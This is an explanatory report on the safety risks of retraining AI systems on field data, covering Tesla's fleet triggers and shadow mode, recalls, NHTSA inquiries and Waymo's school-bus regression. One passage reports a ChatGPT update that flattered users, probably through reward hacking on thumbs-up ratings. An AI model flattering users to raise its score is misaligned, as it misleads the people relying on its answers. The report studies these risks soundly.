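# Safety risks of retraining AI systems on data collected from their own deployment

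## How data from deployed systems returns as training data, and what safety evidence rests on

Companies that sell products built on machine learning often keep training their models after release. They collect recordings, conversations or ratings from the product in use, train on some of that data and release the new version to the same users. This cycle is a retraining loop. Some makers of driver-assistance systems, robotaxis, chatbots and coding agents run one. Retraining can fix faults that tests before release missed, but it can also introduce new ones, so test results from the previous version may not apply to each new version.

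A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that a company can release, so each turn of the loop replaces one checkpoint with another. A data engine is the tools and staff that find useful field data, label it, retrain the model on it and release the new version. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues describe the data engine as Tesla's method and report that OpenAI uses the same kind of process (*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, 2024). A common synonym is "data flywheel", which Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues use for a pipeline that catches wrong predictions and wrong labels in production, sends them back for relabelling, then retrains and redeploys the model (*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

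Developers can update a deployed system without retraining its model or otherwise changing the model's weights. A carmaker can change a map or a hand-written rule, and a chatbot company can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Public records often describe a change only as a "software update", which does not show whether a model was retrained.

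### Once round the loop

Waymo and OpenAI have both publicly described how data from their deployed systems returns as training data. Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities using an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls these conditions the "operational design domain". OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It launched the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

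Once a version is on the road or online, the company collects data from it. A car with cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) produces far more data than anyone can usefully label. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) recounts that carmakers used to record in bulk and sort afterwards, which gave them mostly ordinary scenes and few rare and dangerous ones. Much therefore depends on how companies select data. Waymo does this largely with another AI model, the Critic, which searches driving logs for poor driving, and it also uses reports from riders and local communities. ChatGPT's users do part of the selection when they choose to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

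A recording of a mistake is of little use for training until a person or program adds a training target. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the targets are improved alternatives to the flagged behaviour, which the company generates and uses to train the driving model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes software that labels the extracted data automatically.

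A chatbot's reply rarely has one correct version, so OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise a score called the reward signal. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals with different weights, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

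Waymo then tests the retrained driver in closed-loop simulation, where the driver's outputs affect what happens next. If the simulated car brakes, the one behind it has to brake too. In open-loop testing, such as replaying a recorded drive, the outputs have no such effect. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car under test. Waymo uses the Critic to verify that the fix worked, and releases the version only if its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk. However, the driver, the simulator and the Critic are all built on one foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the driver and the systems that test it. Waymo does keep a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

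Before releasing a new version of a model to everyone, OpenAI tests it on sets of prompts, has experienced staff talk to it, and runs safety evaluations that can block the launch. The company then runs a small A/B test, in which it gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) discusses rolling out an update gradually across a fleet of vehicles, so that the maker can measure its effects before every vehicle has it. It also notes that this raises ethical issues, presumably because some road users encounter the untried version first. The maker keeps monitoring the released version and uses the data it records in the next round of training.

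### What comes back from the field

A recording from a car usually starts with a trigger, a rule or small classifier on the device that decides which moments to save and upload. Typical conditions are emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026). *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) explains that running triggers on the car's own hardware during the drive favours simple rules. These rules can miss dangerous moments, such as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes close by without braking.

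Shadow mode can catch some of these cases. Engineers run a model on live input without letting it act, then compare its output with what happened. Tesla described the practice in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. Features ran in the background of customers' cars without moving the controls, and Tesla compared them with its Autopilot assistance system and with the way people drove. Such a comparison is open-loop. Engineers can see that the model would have steered left where the driver went straight on, but they cannot tell from the recording what would have happened next or whether the model or the driver was right.

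Users' reactions are a different kind of data because they express approval and don't necessarily contain a correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually cannot tell whether the reply is true, but may still press thumbs-up. Users also cannot rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict a score, such as the chance that a user will like a reply, and use its predictions in place of users' ratings.

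It matters which version of the model produced all this data. On-policy data comes from the version being trained. Ratings of last month's chatbot may concern replies that the current one no longer writes, and recordings of human drivers lack the situations that a self-driving system gets into. Waymo argues on these grounds that no amount of simulation, manual driving or supervised testing can replace the miles its system drives alone. The reasoning is sound, though the argument favours companies that already have large fleets.

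### What a safety case rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes it as a formal way to explain how a company decides that a vehicle may drive on public roads without a human driver.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. Its top claim, supported by three sub-claims, is that version 12 of the driving system is safe enough to carry passengers on this route by day at up to 50 km/h. The company later retrains the perception model, which recognises objects, and calls the result version 13.

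| Sub-claim | Evidence for version 12 | Standing of that evidence for version 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects pedestrians early enough to stop | Detection results on 20,000 labelled images from the route; braking tests on a track | The braking distances stand, the detection results do not |
| The shuttle gives way correctly at every junction | 5,000 closed-loop simulated runs | Doubtful, because the planning software acts on what the perception model reports |
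| If a sensor fails, the shuttle comes to a safe stop | Track tests in which engineers disconnect each sensor in turn | Probably good, if the stopping mechanism does not use the perception model |

Tests before release cannot settle whether the claims in a safety case hold in service. A company also needs safety performance indicators, which are measurements from operation that show whether a claim still holds. The shuttle company might count how often, per 10,000 km, the vehicle brakes hard for a pedestrian it noticed late. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such indicators among the evidence for systems that keep changing, together with regression tests and trends in incidents. Evidence from these indicators builds up slowly, because the events that matter most are rare and version 13 has driven no kilometres in service on the day of its release.

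### Why the evidence belongs to one version

Retraining changes many weights at once, and the same weights affect many behaviours. Engineers therefore can't trace the effects of an update as they can in conventional software, where they can list the changed lines and, with some effort, work out which functions depend on them. For example, retraining meant to improve the detection of cyclists at night can also alter how the system treats motorcycles at noon.

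A new version of a language model can score higher overall yet fail on questions that the old version answered correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of openly available models on the same questions. Between Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 4.8 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 got 85 of the 1,047 problems that Llama 3 had solved wrong. Between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test rose by 1.8 points, but the new version missed 234 of the 826 questions that the old one had answered correctly.

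Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, since the losses clustered where the old model had been unsure. That explanation is weaker for mathematics and weaker still for programming, where the old model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers would be lost. Sheng and Lu also looked for a measurement that would predict the losses across all tasks and models, but found none. The models were ordinary new releases, not systems retrained on deployment data, so the figures don't show how often such retraining causes these losses. They do show that a higher average score is poor evidence that a new model has kept the old one's abilities.

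Safety behaviour can change in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two small language models were trained further on harmless questions and answers, then given 440 unsafe requests. In every case the retrained model complied with substantially more of the requests than the original had. The results also varied by chance. Five training runs of one model that differed only in random seed gave compliance rates from 73% to 82%. Safety declined much less when a model was trained on answers it had written itself, which are close to on-policy data. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from new material, which is what companies collect field data to obtain.

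*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can lower or raise measured safety, depending on the benchmark. Either way, the old score in a safety case belongs to a checkpoint that is no longer running. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore recommends that a safety case state the model version it covers and treat model updates as grounds for reassessment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) would allow targeted tests after a minor change and reserve a new evaluation of the whole system for changes in core behaviour. Engineers have also proposed several ways of building a safety case so that they can update it in parts.

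The problem was slow to get attention. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues concluded that updating a model with data from its own operation had no clear counterpart in software engineering. Of the twelve assurance methods they listed for deployed models, two dealt with updating. They suspected the reason was that few if any manufacturers then had large numbers of autonomous systems in use. By August 2026 Waymo alone had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

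### How a loop can harm safety, and the case for running one

The most obvious harm is a regression, meaning a fault or loss of performance that an update introduces. Biased data selection is harder to notice. Triggers and user ratings over-represent some situations, and a hazard that neither picks up never enters the training data.

Rewards can also diverge from what the designers want, and a model may then raise its score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. A reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery. The model's own actions also change the data. Drivers and users adapt to the system, so the next version learns from behaviour that the previous one caused. Ashmore and colleagues called changes of this kind "especially pernicious".

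A company could avoid regressions by never retraining its model, but the model's inputs would still change. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images encounters people in winter clothes. A dog crosses the road in front of a model whose list of object types doesn't include dogs. Snow, fog and failing sensors degrade the input. In all these cases the error rate can rise even though the weights stay the same, which is one reason some researchers deny that a fixed model is safer.

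Field data also exposes faults that existed before deployment. Waymo reports that driving without a human on board reveals situations that simulations and human drivers tend to mask, and OpenAI concluded from its withdrawn update that its evaluations "won't catch everything". Both companies profit from collecting data and so have reason to say this, but there are also independent reasons to believe it. Ferreira and colleagues note that training data covers only a small subset of what can happen in the real world, and testers can write tests only for situations they have thought of.

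## Tesla's fleet data collection and shadow mode

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises and remains responsible for the car. Customers who drive with FSD also supply much of its training data. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated company page, describes a training set that engineers select from the recordings of millions of cars. Tesla has publicly described parts of this retraining process since 2018, but most of the detail dates from 2019 to 2021, when the software had a different design.

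### A bicycle on the back of a car

At its 2019 Autonomy Day presentation, Tesla explained its data engine with the example of bicycles on car racks. Its object detector recognised cars and bicycles separately, so when a car ahead carried a bicycle, the detector could report both, as if a bicycle were in the middle of the road right behind a moving car. The driving software treated bicycles as especially important to avoid because they usually have people on them.

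Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, an undated article from an electronics distributor, suggests two ways Tesla may have noticed such a fault. The output of a network in shadow mode may have differed from the driver's actions or shown low confidence. Alternatively, drivers may have taken over when the Autopilot assistance system reacted to a bicycle that posed no danger. Staff then looked at the recordings and saw the bike racks.

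A handful of recordings is too few to retrain a detector, so Tesla had its fleet send more pictures of bicycles on or near cars. Tesla collects such data with triggers. *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, by the newsletter writer codecompass00, explains them using a patent by Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's senior director of AI. The car's main network turns camera images into features, which are intermediate numbers that describe shapes and objects. Each trigger uses these features to compute a score for one thing, such as a bicycle on a rack, and the car uploads the data if the score passes a threshold.

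Because the main network has already done most of the processing, engineers can train a trigger on a small set of examples, and a car can run several at once. Engineers can also restrict when a trigger runs, so that one that detects tunnel exits, for example, runs only where the map shows a tunnel. Triggers are separate from the driving software, so Tesla can send out a new one and start collecting data within minutes, without changing how any car drives.

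If the main network's features barely register an object, a trigger that reads those features may miss it too.

Tesla used the same method for stop signs hidden behind branches or other vehicles. According to the article *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Tesla's engineers first trained a detector for hidden signs on images they already had. They then sent it to the fleet to collect similar images, and received tens of thousands. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers by the time of Karpathy's 2021 conference talk.

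Customers' cars upload only some of the data that matches. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, also undated, states that owners must opt in to "Fleet Learning", that cars collect video clips for it only in limited scenarios, and that a clip may take up several megabytes. A weak connection or low battery can limit the data further, and a recording may not cover an entire event.

Labellers then decide what each image shows. Accounts differ on how they did this in the bicycle example. According to Arrow, they sorted the images into real bicycles, bicycles behind a car, bicycles on a roof and none of these. According to Towards AI's notes on a talk by Karpathy, they labelled the car and its bicycle as a single object, a car. Either method could teach the detector that a bicycle on a rack is not a cyclist. By 2021, Tesla was also labelling data with radar and with neural networks too large and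 slow to run in a car.

Tesla retrains the detector on the new labels and returns it to the fleet in shadow mode, where engineers look for further mistakes. They can repeat the cycle several times before a version controls any customer's car.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), a talk that Tesla's head of AI gave in early 2026, describes a single end-to-end network that takes in video from eight cameras, sound, the car's speed and navigation instructions, and outputs steering and acceleration. The older design had separate parts for recognising objects and planning a path.

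Engineers fixed the bicycle fault by correcting an object's label, but an end-to-end network learns mainly which action to take. Elluswamy says the right action can be what a human driver did or what earned the highest reward. A recording of good driving can therefore serve as its own label, but the network has to infer why the driver braked. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amount to roughly two billion tokens, or units of data, from which the network must produce two numbers. It can easily learn to brake for something that was often present when people braked but was not the reason they did.

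The cars still select which driving data Tesla collects. The fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data a day, and Elluswamy calls collecting all of it a "tremendous waste of resources." Tesla instead looks for moments its engineers have defined as interesting, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road.

Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part and argues that it has to be closed-loop. Tesla has trained a second network to act as a simulator, generating video for all eight cameras in response to the driving network's actions. Engineers use it to replay old failures. In one, a car passed close to a pedestrian with a dog and the driver took over. In the simulated replay, a newer network gives the pedestrian more room. The simulator left out a stop sign that was in the original scene, which Elluswamy dismissed as unimportant to this test. That seems fair for a test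 of distance from a pedestrian, but the omission would matter in a test of behaviour at the junction.

Elluswamy also said that cars using FSD travel at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven cars. This figure covers billions of miles, so it combines results from many versions of the software.

### What shadow mode can measure

Tesla has also used shadow mode as an argument to a regulator. In the letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that Automotive Testing Technology International published in 2018, Tesla reported that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads during the year it covered. Companies in the programme had to count disengagements, the occasions when a test vehicle left autonomous mode, but Tesla had none. It pointed to billions of miles of data from customers' cars and argued that this data let it develop its system more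 efficiently than a few test vehicles could.

Shadow mode provides some useful evidence. If Tesla runs a new emergency-braking function in the background, engineers can count a false alarm when the function would have braked hard on an empty road and the driver carried on without trouble. They can count a probable miss when the driver braked hard for a stopped lorry and the function did nothing. Predictions are even easier to check. When a network predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the next few seconds of video show whether it did. These checks are inexpensive and put nobody at risk, and a large fleet can provide enough data to estimate rates for fairly rare events.

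The comparison is still open-loop, so small errors can go unnoticed. Suppose a model steers slightly too far to the right, enough to move the car 5 cm across the lane every second. In shadow mode the human driver keeps the car in the middle, so the model always receives a view from there and its steering differs only trivially from the driver's. If the model were driving, the same error could put the car a metre off course after 20 seconds. The model might correct the drift, but engineers cannot tell from the recording, because the car was never off course in it.

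The recordings also lack other people's reactions to what the model would have done, for the same reason. A cyclist might have swerved if the model had pulled out, and a following car might have hit a vehicle that braked unnecessarily. Shadow mode also can't test how well the driver supervises the system, because during the recording the driver is steering and presumably paying attention. After release, the same person watches FSD drive and may take a second or two to realize that it is about to run a red light.

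The model can also disagree with the driver without being wrong. If a driver rolls through a stop sign where the model would stop, the model is right. Both choices may be safe if the driver overtakes a slow van and the model would wait behind it. Arrow describes a check at this stage, in which Tesla tries to exclude cases where the human drove badly. Without such a check, training on disagreements would teach the model drivers' bad habits.

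Agreement between the driver and the model can also mislead. If both miss a child between two parked cars, and the child stays on the pavement, the comparison shows a match. Interventions while FSD is driving are similarly ambiguous, because people take over out of caution or impatience as well as to prevent a crash.

### Two equally common hazards

Triggers also affect which hazards appear in the model's training and test data. In an invented example, a fleet meets cars cutting in sharply and debris in the lane 10,000 times each in a month. Drivers brake hard for the cars, and triggers save 90% of those cases. Most drivers steer around the debris so gently that triggers save only 5% of the debris cases. Engineers train the model on four fifths of the saved clips and test it on the rest.

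After training, the model handles 98% of the cut-ins correctly and 60% of the debris.

| | Car cutting in | Debris in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters on the road | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clips that triggers save | 9,000 | 500 |
| Clips in the training set | 7,200 | 400 |
| Clips in the test set | 1,800 | 100 |
| Failures in the test set | 36 | 40 |
| Failures in the next 10,000 encounters with each hazard | 200 | 4,000 |

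The model scores 96% on the test set, failing on 76 of 1,900 clips. On the road, where the two hazards are equally common, it succeeds only 79% of the time. Debris causes 20 times as many failures as cut-ins there, but an engineer reading the test results would conclude that the two cause about the same number. The training set has the same imbalance as the test set, with 18 cut-ins for every piece of debris, which may be why the model handles debris badly.

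Engineers could correct the score if they knew what share of encounters each trigger catches. They would count each debris clip as 20 encounters and each cut-in as 1.1, which would give a score of 79%. To learn those shares, they need recordings that no trigger selected, such as a random sample of all driving. The sample has to be very large, because if debris appears in one clip out of 100,000, a million random clips would contain about ten examples. Weighting also assumes that the saved clips resemble the missed ones. The debris that triggers caught probably made drivers swerve, and may be larger or easier to see than the rest.

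Tesla's opt-in rule also filters the data. If owners in some regions share less, the training set will contain fewer examples of those regions' hazards, however good the triggers are.

### Failures nobody thought of

According to codecompass00, Tesla begins targeted collection after its team discovers a failure. One objection is that engineers can't write a trigger for something they haven't imagined. In its report on the 221 triggers, Dynamically Typed suggested that the next one could be for a lorry carrying traffic lights that were switched off.

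Waymo's argument that human drivers mask some situations applies especially to Tesla's data, because most of it comes from cars with a driver. Waymo has a commercial interest in making this argument, since it competes with Tesla for robotaxi passengers. Tesla now collects some driverless data too, after removing the safety monitors from robotaxis in Austin in early 2026.

Shadow mode partly answers the objection, because a trigger that fires whenever the model and the driver disagree works without a name for the object in the road. The trigger fails when neither the driver nor the model reacts to the object.

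Tesla has mostly responded in public by pointing to the size of its fleet. In a post on X, it said that its cars cover half a million miles, a long lifetime of driving, every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario "no matter how rare". At that rate the fleet drives about 200 million miles a day, so even an event that occurs once in 100 million miles would happen about twice a day. But such an event helps the model only if the car saves the clip and training on it works. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, quoted the post in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) and asked Tesla whether the post was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has.

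Elluswamy gave a better answer in the 2026 talk. Engineers can add a hazard to an ordinary recording, such as another vehicle moving in a way it never did, and test situations the fleet may never have met. They don't have to wait for an event, but someone still has to decide what to insert or devise a way to search for it. Elluswamy argued that the simulator can check the driving network independently because Tesla trains the two differently. But both draw on common data. If triggers rarely save a type of event, the simulator may depict it badly and the driving network may handle it badly, so a test could miss the problem.

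### The withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3

In October 2021 Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3 (firmware 2021.36.5.2) to customers in its early-access programme, then withdrew it within hours because cars were braking for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with NHTSA, describes the sequence of events.

Tesla released the firmware late on Saturday 23 October. On Sunday morning customers began to report false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Within hours Tesla had cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off the two functions, restored an earlier version, or both. By Sunday evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. On Tuesday Tesla decided to declare a recall.

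Tesla first counted 11,704 cars, and all but 17 had the new software by 29 October. It later raised the total to 11,728 and reported that all of them had it by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla blamed a communication fault between two chips and did not attribute the problem to retraining. When a car woke from a mode in which one of the chips sleeps to save power, the chips could lose their connection. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently and produced negative speed readings for other vehicles, which could set off the warnings and the brakes. The release may also have contained retrained networks, but the fix Tesla described restores the connection between the chips. The case therefore provides evidence about updates in general but little about the risks of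 learning from field data.

The episode does show how fast a fleet can reveal a fault and how fast a manufacturer can reverse one. Both depended on the kind of fault. Unexpected braking, with a chime and a message on the screen, is hard to overlook, and Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars. A fault that occurs once every 10 million km would take much longer to appear. If each of the 11,728 cars drove 50 km a day, the fleet would encounter it about once every 17 days. The emergency measures also had a drawback, because Tesla switched off emergency braking on some cars, which then drove without it until the correction arrived.

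### NHTSA's open investigations

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns missing warnings, which are much harder to notice than false ones. FSD is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras' view, and to alert the driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in such conditions. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 18 March 2026) reports nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the impact.

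Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA wrote its summary, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. In April 2025 Tesla told investors that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare, and NHTSA is now asking for the technical details and test results.

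NHTSA also reported that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling had prevented the company from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. This is a serious weakness for a company that relies on its fleet to find rare failures, because crashes are among the events it most needs to find.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported. NHTSA (2026) said at the start of the analysis that it would evaluate the detection system's performance and Tesla's updates to the system.

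The information request that followed in July covers training in more detail than such records usually do. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the detection system, and on what dates Tesla changed those sets. It also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents. For updates since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, Tesla must state whether it adjusted a threshold, enlarged a dataset or improved the labels, and whether the change caused the system to miss more real hazards. The answers could show which updates involved retraining.

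A second investigation concerns traffic violations, mainly running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, when the inquiry opened in October. Several had occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there, but did not specify what it had done. If Tesla retrained the system, the change could affect how cars behave at every junction, not just the one that a map correction might have fixed.

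European authorities must approve a system like FSD before customers can use it, but NHTSA acts mainly after release and has to reconstruct what changed. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for the software and map versions in each incident. It also asked Tesla to describe every relevant update, give its assessment of the update's effect on safety, and say whether it would file a recall for it. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 13 April to answer the question about updates, because Tesla said it had a large volume of data to review.

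NHTSA has accepted updates as a remedy before. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked car with nobody inside, after Tesla issued several updates. According to Carrier Management (2026), some of them were meant to reduce errors when snow or condensation affected the cameras. In the low-visibility case, Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA gave it more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

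## Waymo's school-bus defect and the fix that followed

Waymo owns the robotaxis it runs, so it knows which software each car has and can update the whole fleet itself. In the retraining loop Waymo has described publicly, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, and Waymo trains the next version on better alternatives.

In autumn 2025 a new release caused some of Waymo's cars to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, gives a cause and a timeline. The case is firm evidence of how an update can cause a regression, but the report mentions neither the Critic nor retraining, so it is unclear whether a retraining loop caused this one.

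### A stopped car that drove on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in the defect that Waymo reported, a car that had stopped or was stopping drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

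An older feature of Waymo's software keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Another part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how it makes those predictions. With the new method, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

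Waymo states that the feature predated the August release and that the behaviour appeared only with that release. A change of "method" could mean retrained weights, a different kind of model or rewritten code. If Waymo retrained the prediction model, the report does not show whether it used data from the fleet to do so.

Waymo says the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo does not mention returning to the old prediction method. It seems that the older feature for making way for other vehicles had always lacked an exception for school buses, and that the old predictions had kept this from causing problems.

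### How both parts could pass their tests

An improvement in one part can cause a fault in another. Suppose, hypothetically, that the prediction software estimates the chance that a stopped bus will pull away within five seconds. The older feature moves the car on whenever that estimate exceeds 50%, because the car might otherwise block the bus.

| Moment | How often the bus really leaves within 5 seconds | Old estimate | New estimate | What the car does with the new estimate |
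|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children are boarding | 2% | 10% | 3% | Waits |
| The last child is aboard, the arm is still out | 70% | 30% | 70% | Drives on illegally |
| The arm is folded, the lights are off | 95% | 80% | 95% | Drives on legally |

The new estimates are closer to the truth in every row, so engineers who test only the prediction software would approve it. They might not test the older feature at all, since nobody has changed it. If they tested that feature on its own, they would probably use estimates recorded from the old software. None of those exceeds 50% while the arm is out, so the feature would pass too.

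To find the fault, engineers have to run both parts together in a scene with a school bus and continue the test after the car stops, because a test that counts a full stop as a pass would end too early. Closed-loop simulation can run the parts together, but the simulated bus has to behave enough like a real one to produce the high estimate.

In this example, the evidence that the older feature was safe depended on the old predictions. Unless engineers had recorded that dependency, they would have had no obvious reason to re-examine the feature when the predictions changed.

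Waymo has not published the actual thresholds, and its recall report does not list the tests that the August release passed. The report also does not mention the validation layer that checks planned paths against traffic law, so it is unclear whether that layer was running in these cars or whether it covered school-bus rules.

### From the first event to the recall

The first known event happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found it through field monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. The company only later recognised it as the first case of the defect.

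An incident in Atlanta on the same day received much more attention. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its other side while students were getting off nearby. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

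Neither Waymo's recall report nor NHTSA's opening document connects the two events. Waymo said that the bus in the Atlanta incident was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If that is right, the main problem was visibility, and a change to the priority-vehicle feature might not have prevented the incident.

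In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing school buses with their stop arms out. They identified the defect and wrote a fix. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. After validating the update, Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November. The update also included other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses.

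Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall required no further work. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

Waymo decided to release a hotfix 38 days after the first known event, and every car had it by day 56. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles over those eight weeks. Tesla withdrew FSD Beta 10.3 within hours, but that fault caused loud warnings and sudden braking with a driver there to notice. A Waymo car that pulls away smoothly from a stopped bus doesn't alarm anyone inside, and its recording looks like ordinary driving unless the software that searches the logs also detects that the stop arm was out.

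*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras do not depend on Waymo's software, so they can catch a car that passes a bus even if the car's software never recognised the bus's signals. A trigger in the car would probably miss such a case because it would not recognise the signals either.

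### Whether to keep driving near schools

While the fix was incomplete, Waymo could have gone back to the previous release, as Tesla did with FSD Beta 10.3, though it would have lost any other improvements in the August release. The recall report does not discuss rolling back. Waymo could also have kept its cars away from school buses when children use them.

In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. One video showed a car passing a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours, whether it had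 a fix and whether it would file a recall.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the recent updates were sufficient and that it would not suspend service as the Texas authorities had asked, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo did restrict its cars over a later defect involving construction zones, when its Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes (Waymo, 2026). The company began updating those cars on 16 June 2026 and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

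Limiting operating hours can work even if engineers haven't found the right cause. This would have been useful in Austin, where cars kept passing school buses after the update, apparently for more than one reason.

### The count in Austin

By 20 November, Austin ISD had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The district wrote that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo gave assurances that software updates were in place. NewsNation puts that number at seven for what appears to be a similar period. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

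The dates only weakly support this conclusion. The district had filmed all 19 violations by 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, but Waymo did not finish installing the hotfix until 17 November, so any of the cars in the five violations may still have had the old software. The district did have grounds to complain about the letter, since Waymo sent it on the day the rollout began.

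The 19 violations also outnumber the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. Waymo may not yet have connected some of the violations to it, or some may have had another cause. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that some of the cars did not stop at all before passing. A car that never slowed down would not fit the behaviour described in the recall report, so the hotfix's change of priorities might not have helped.

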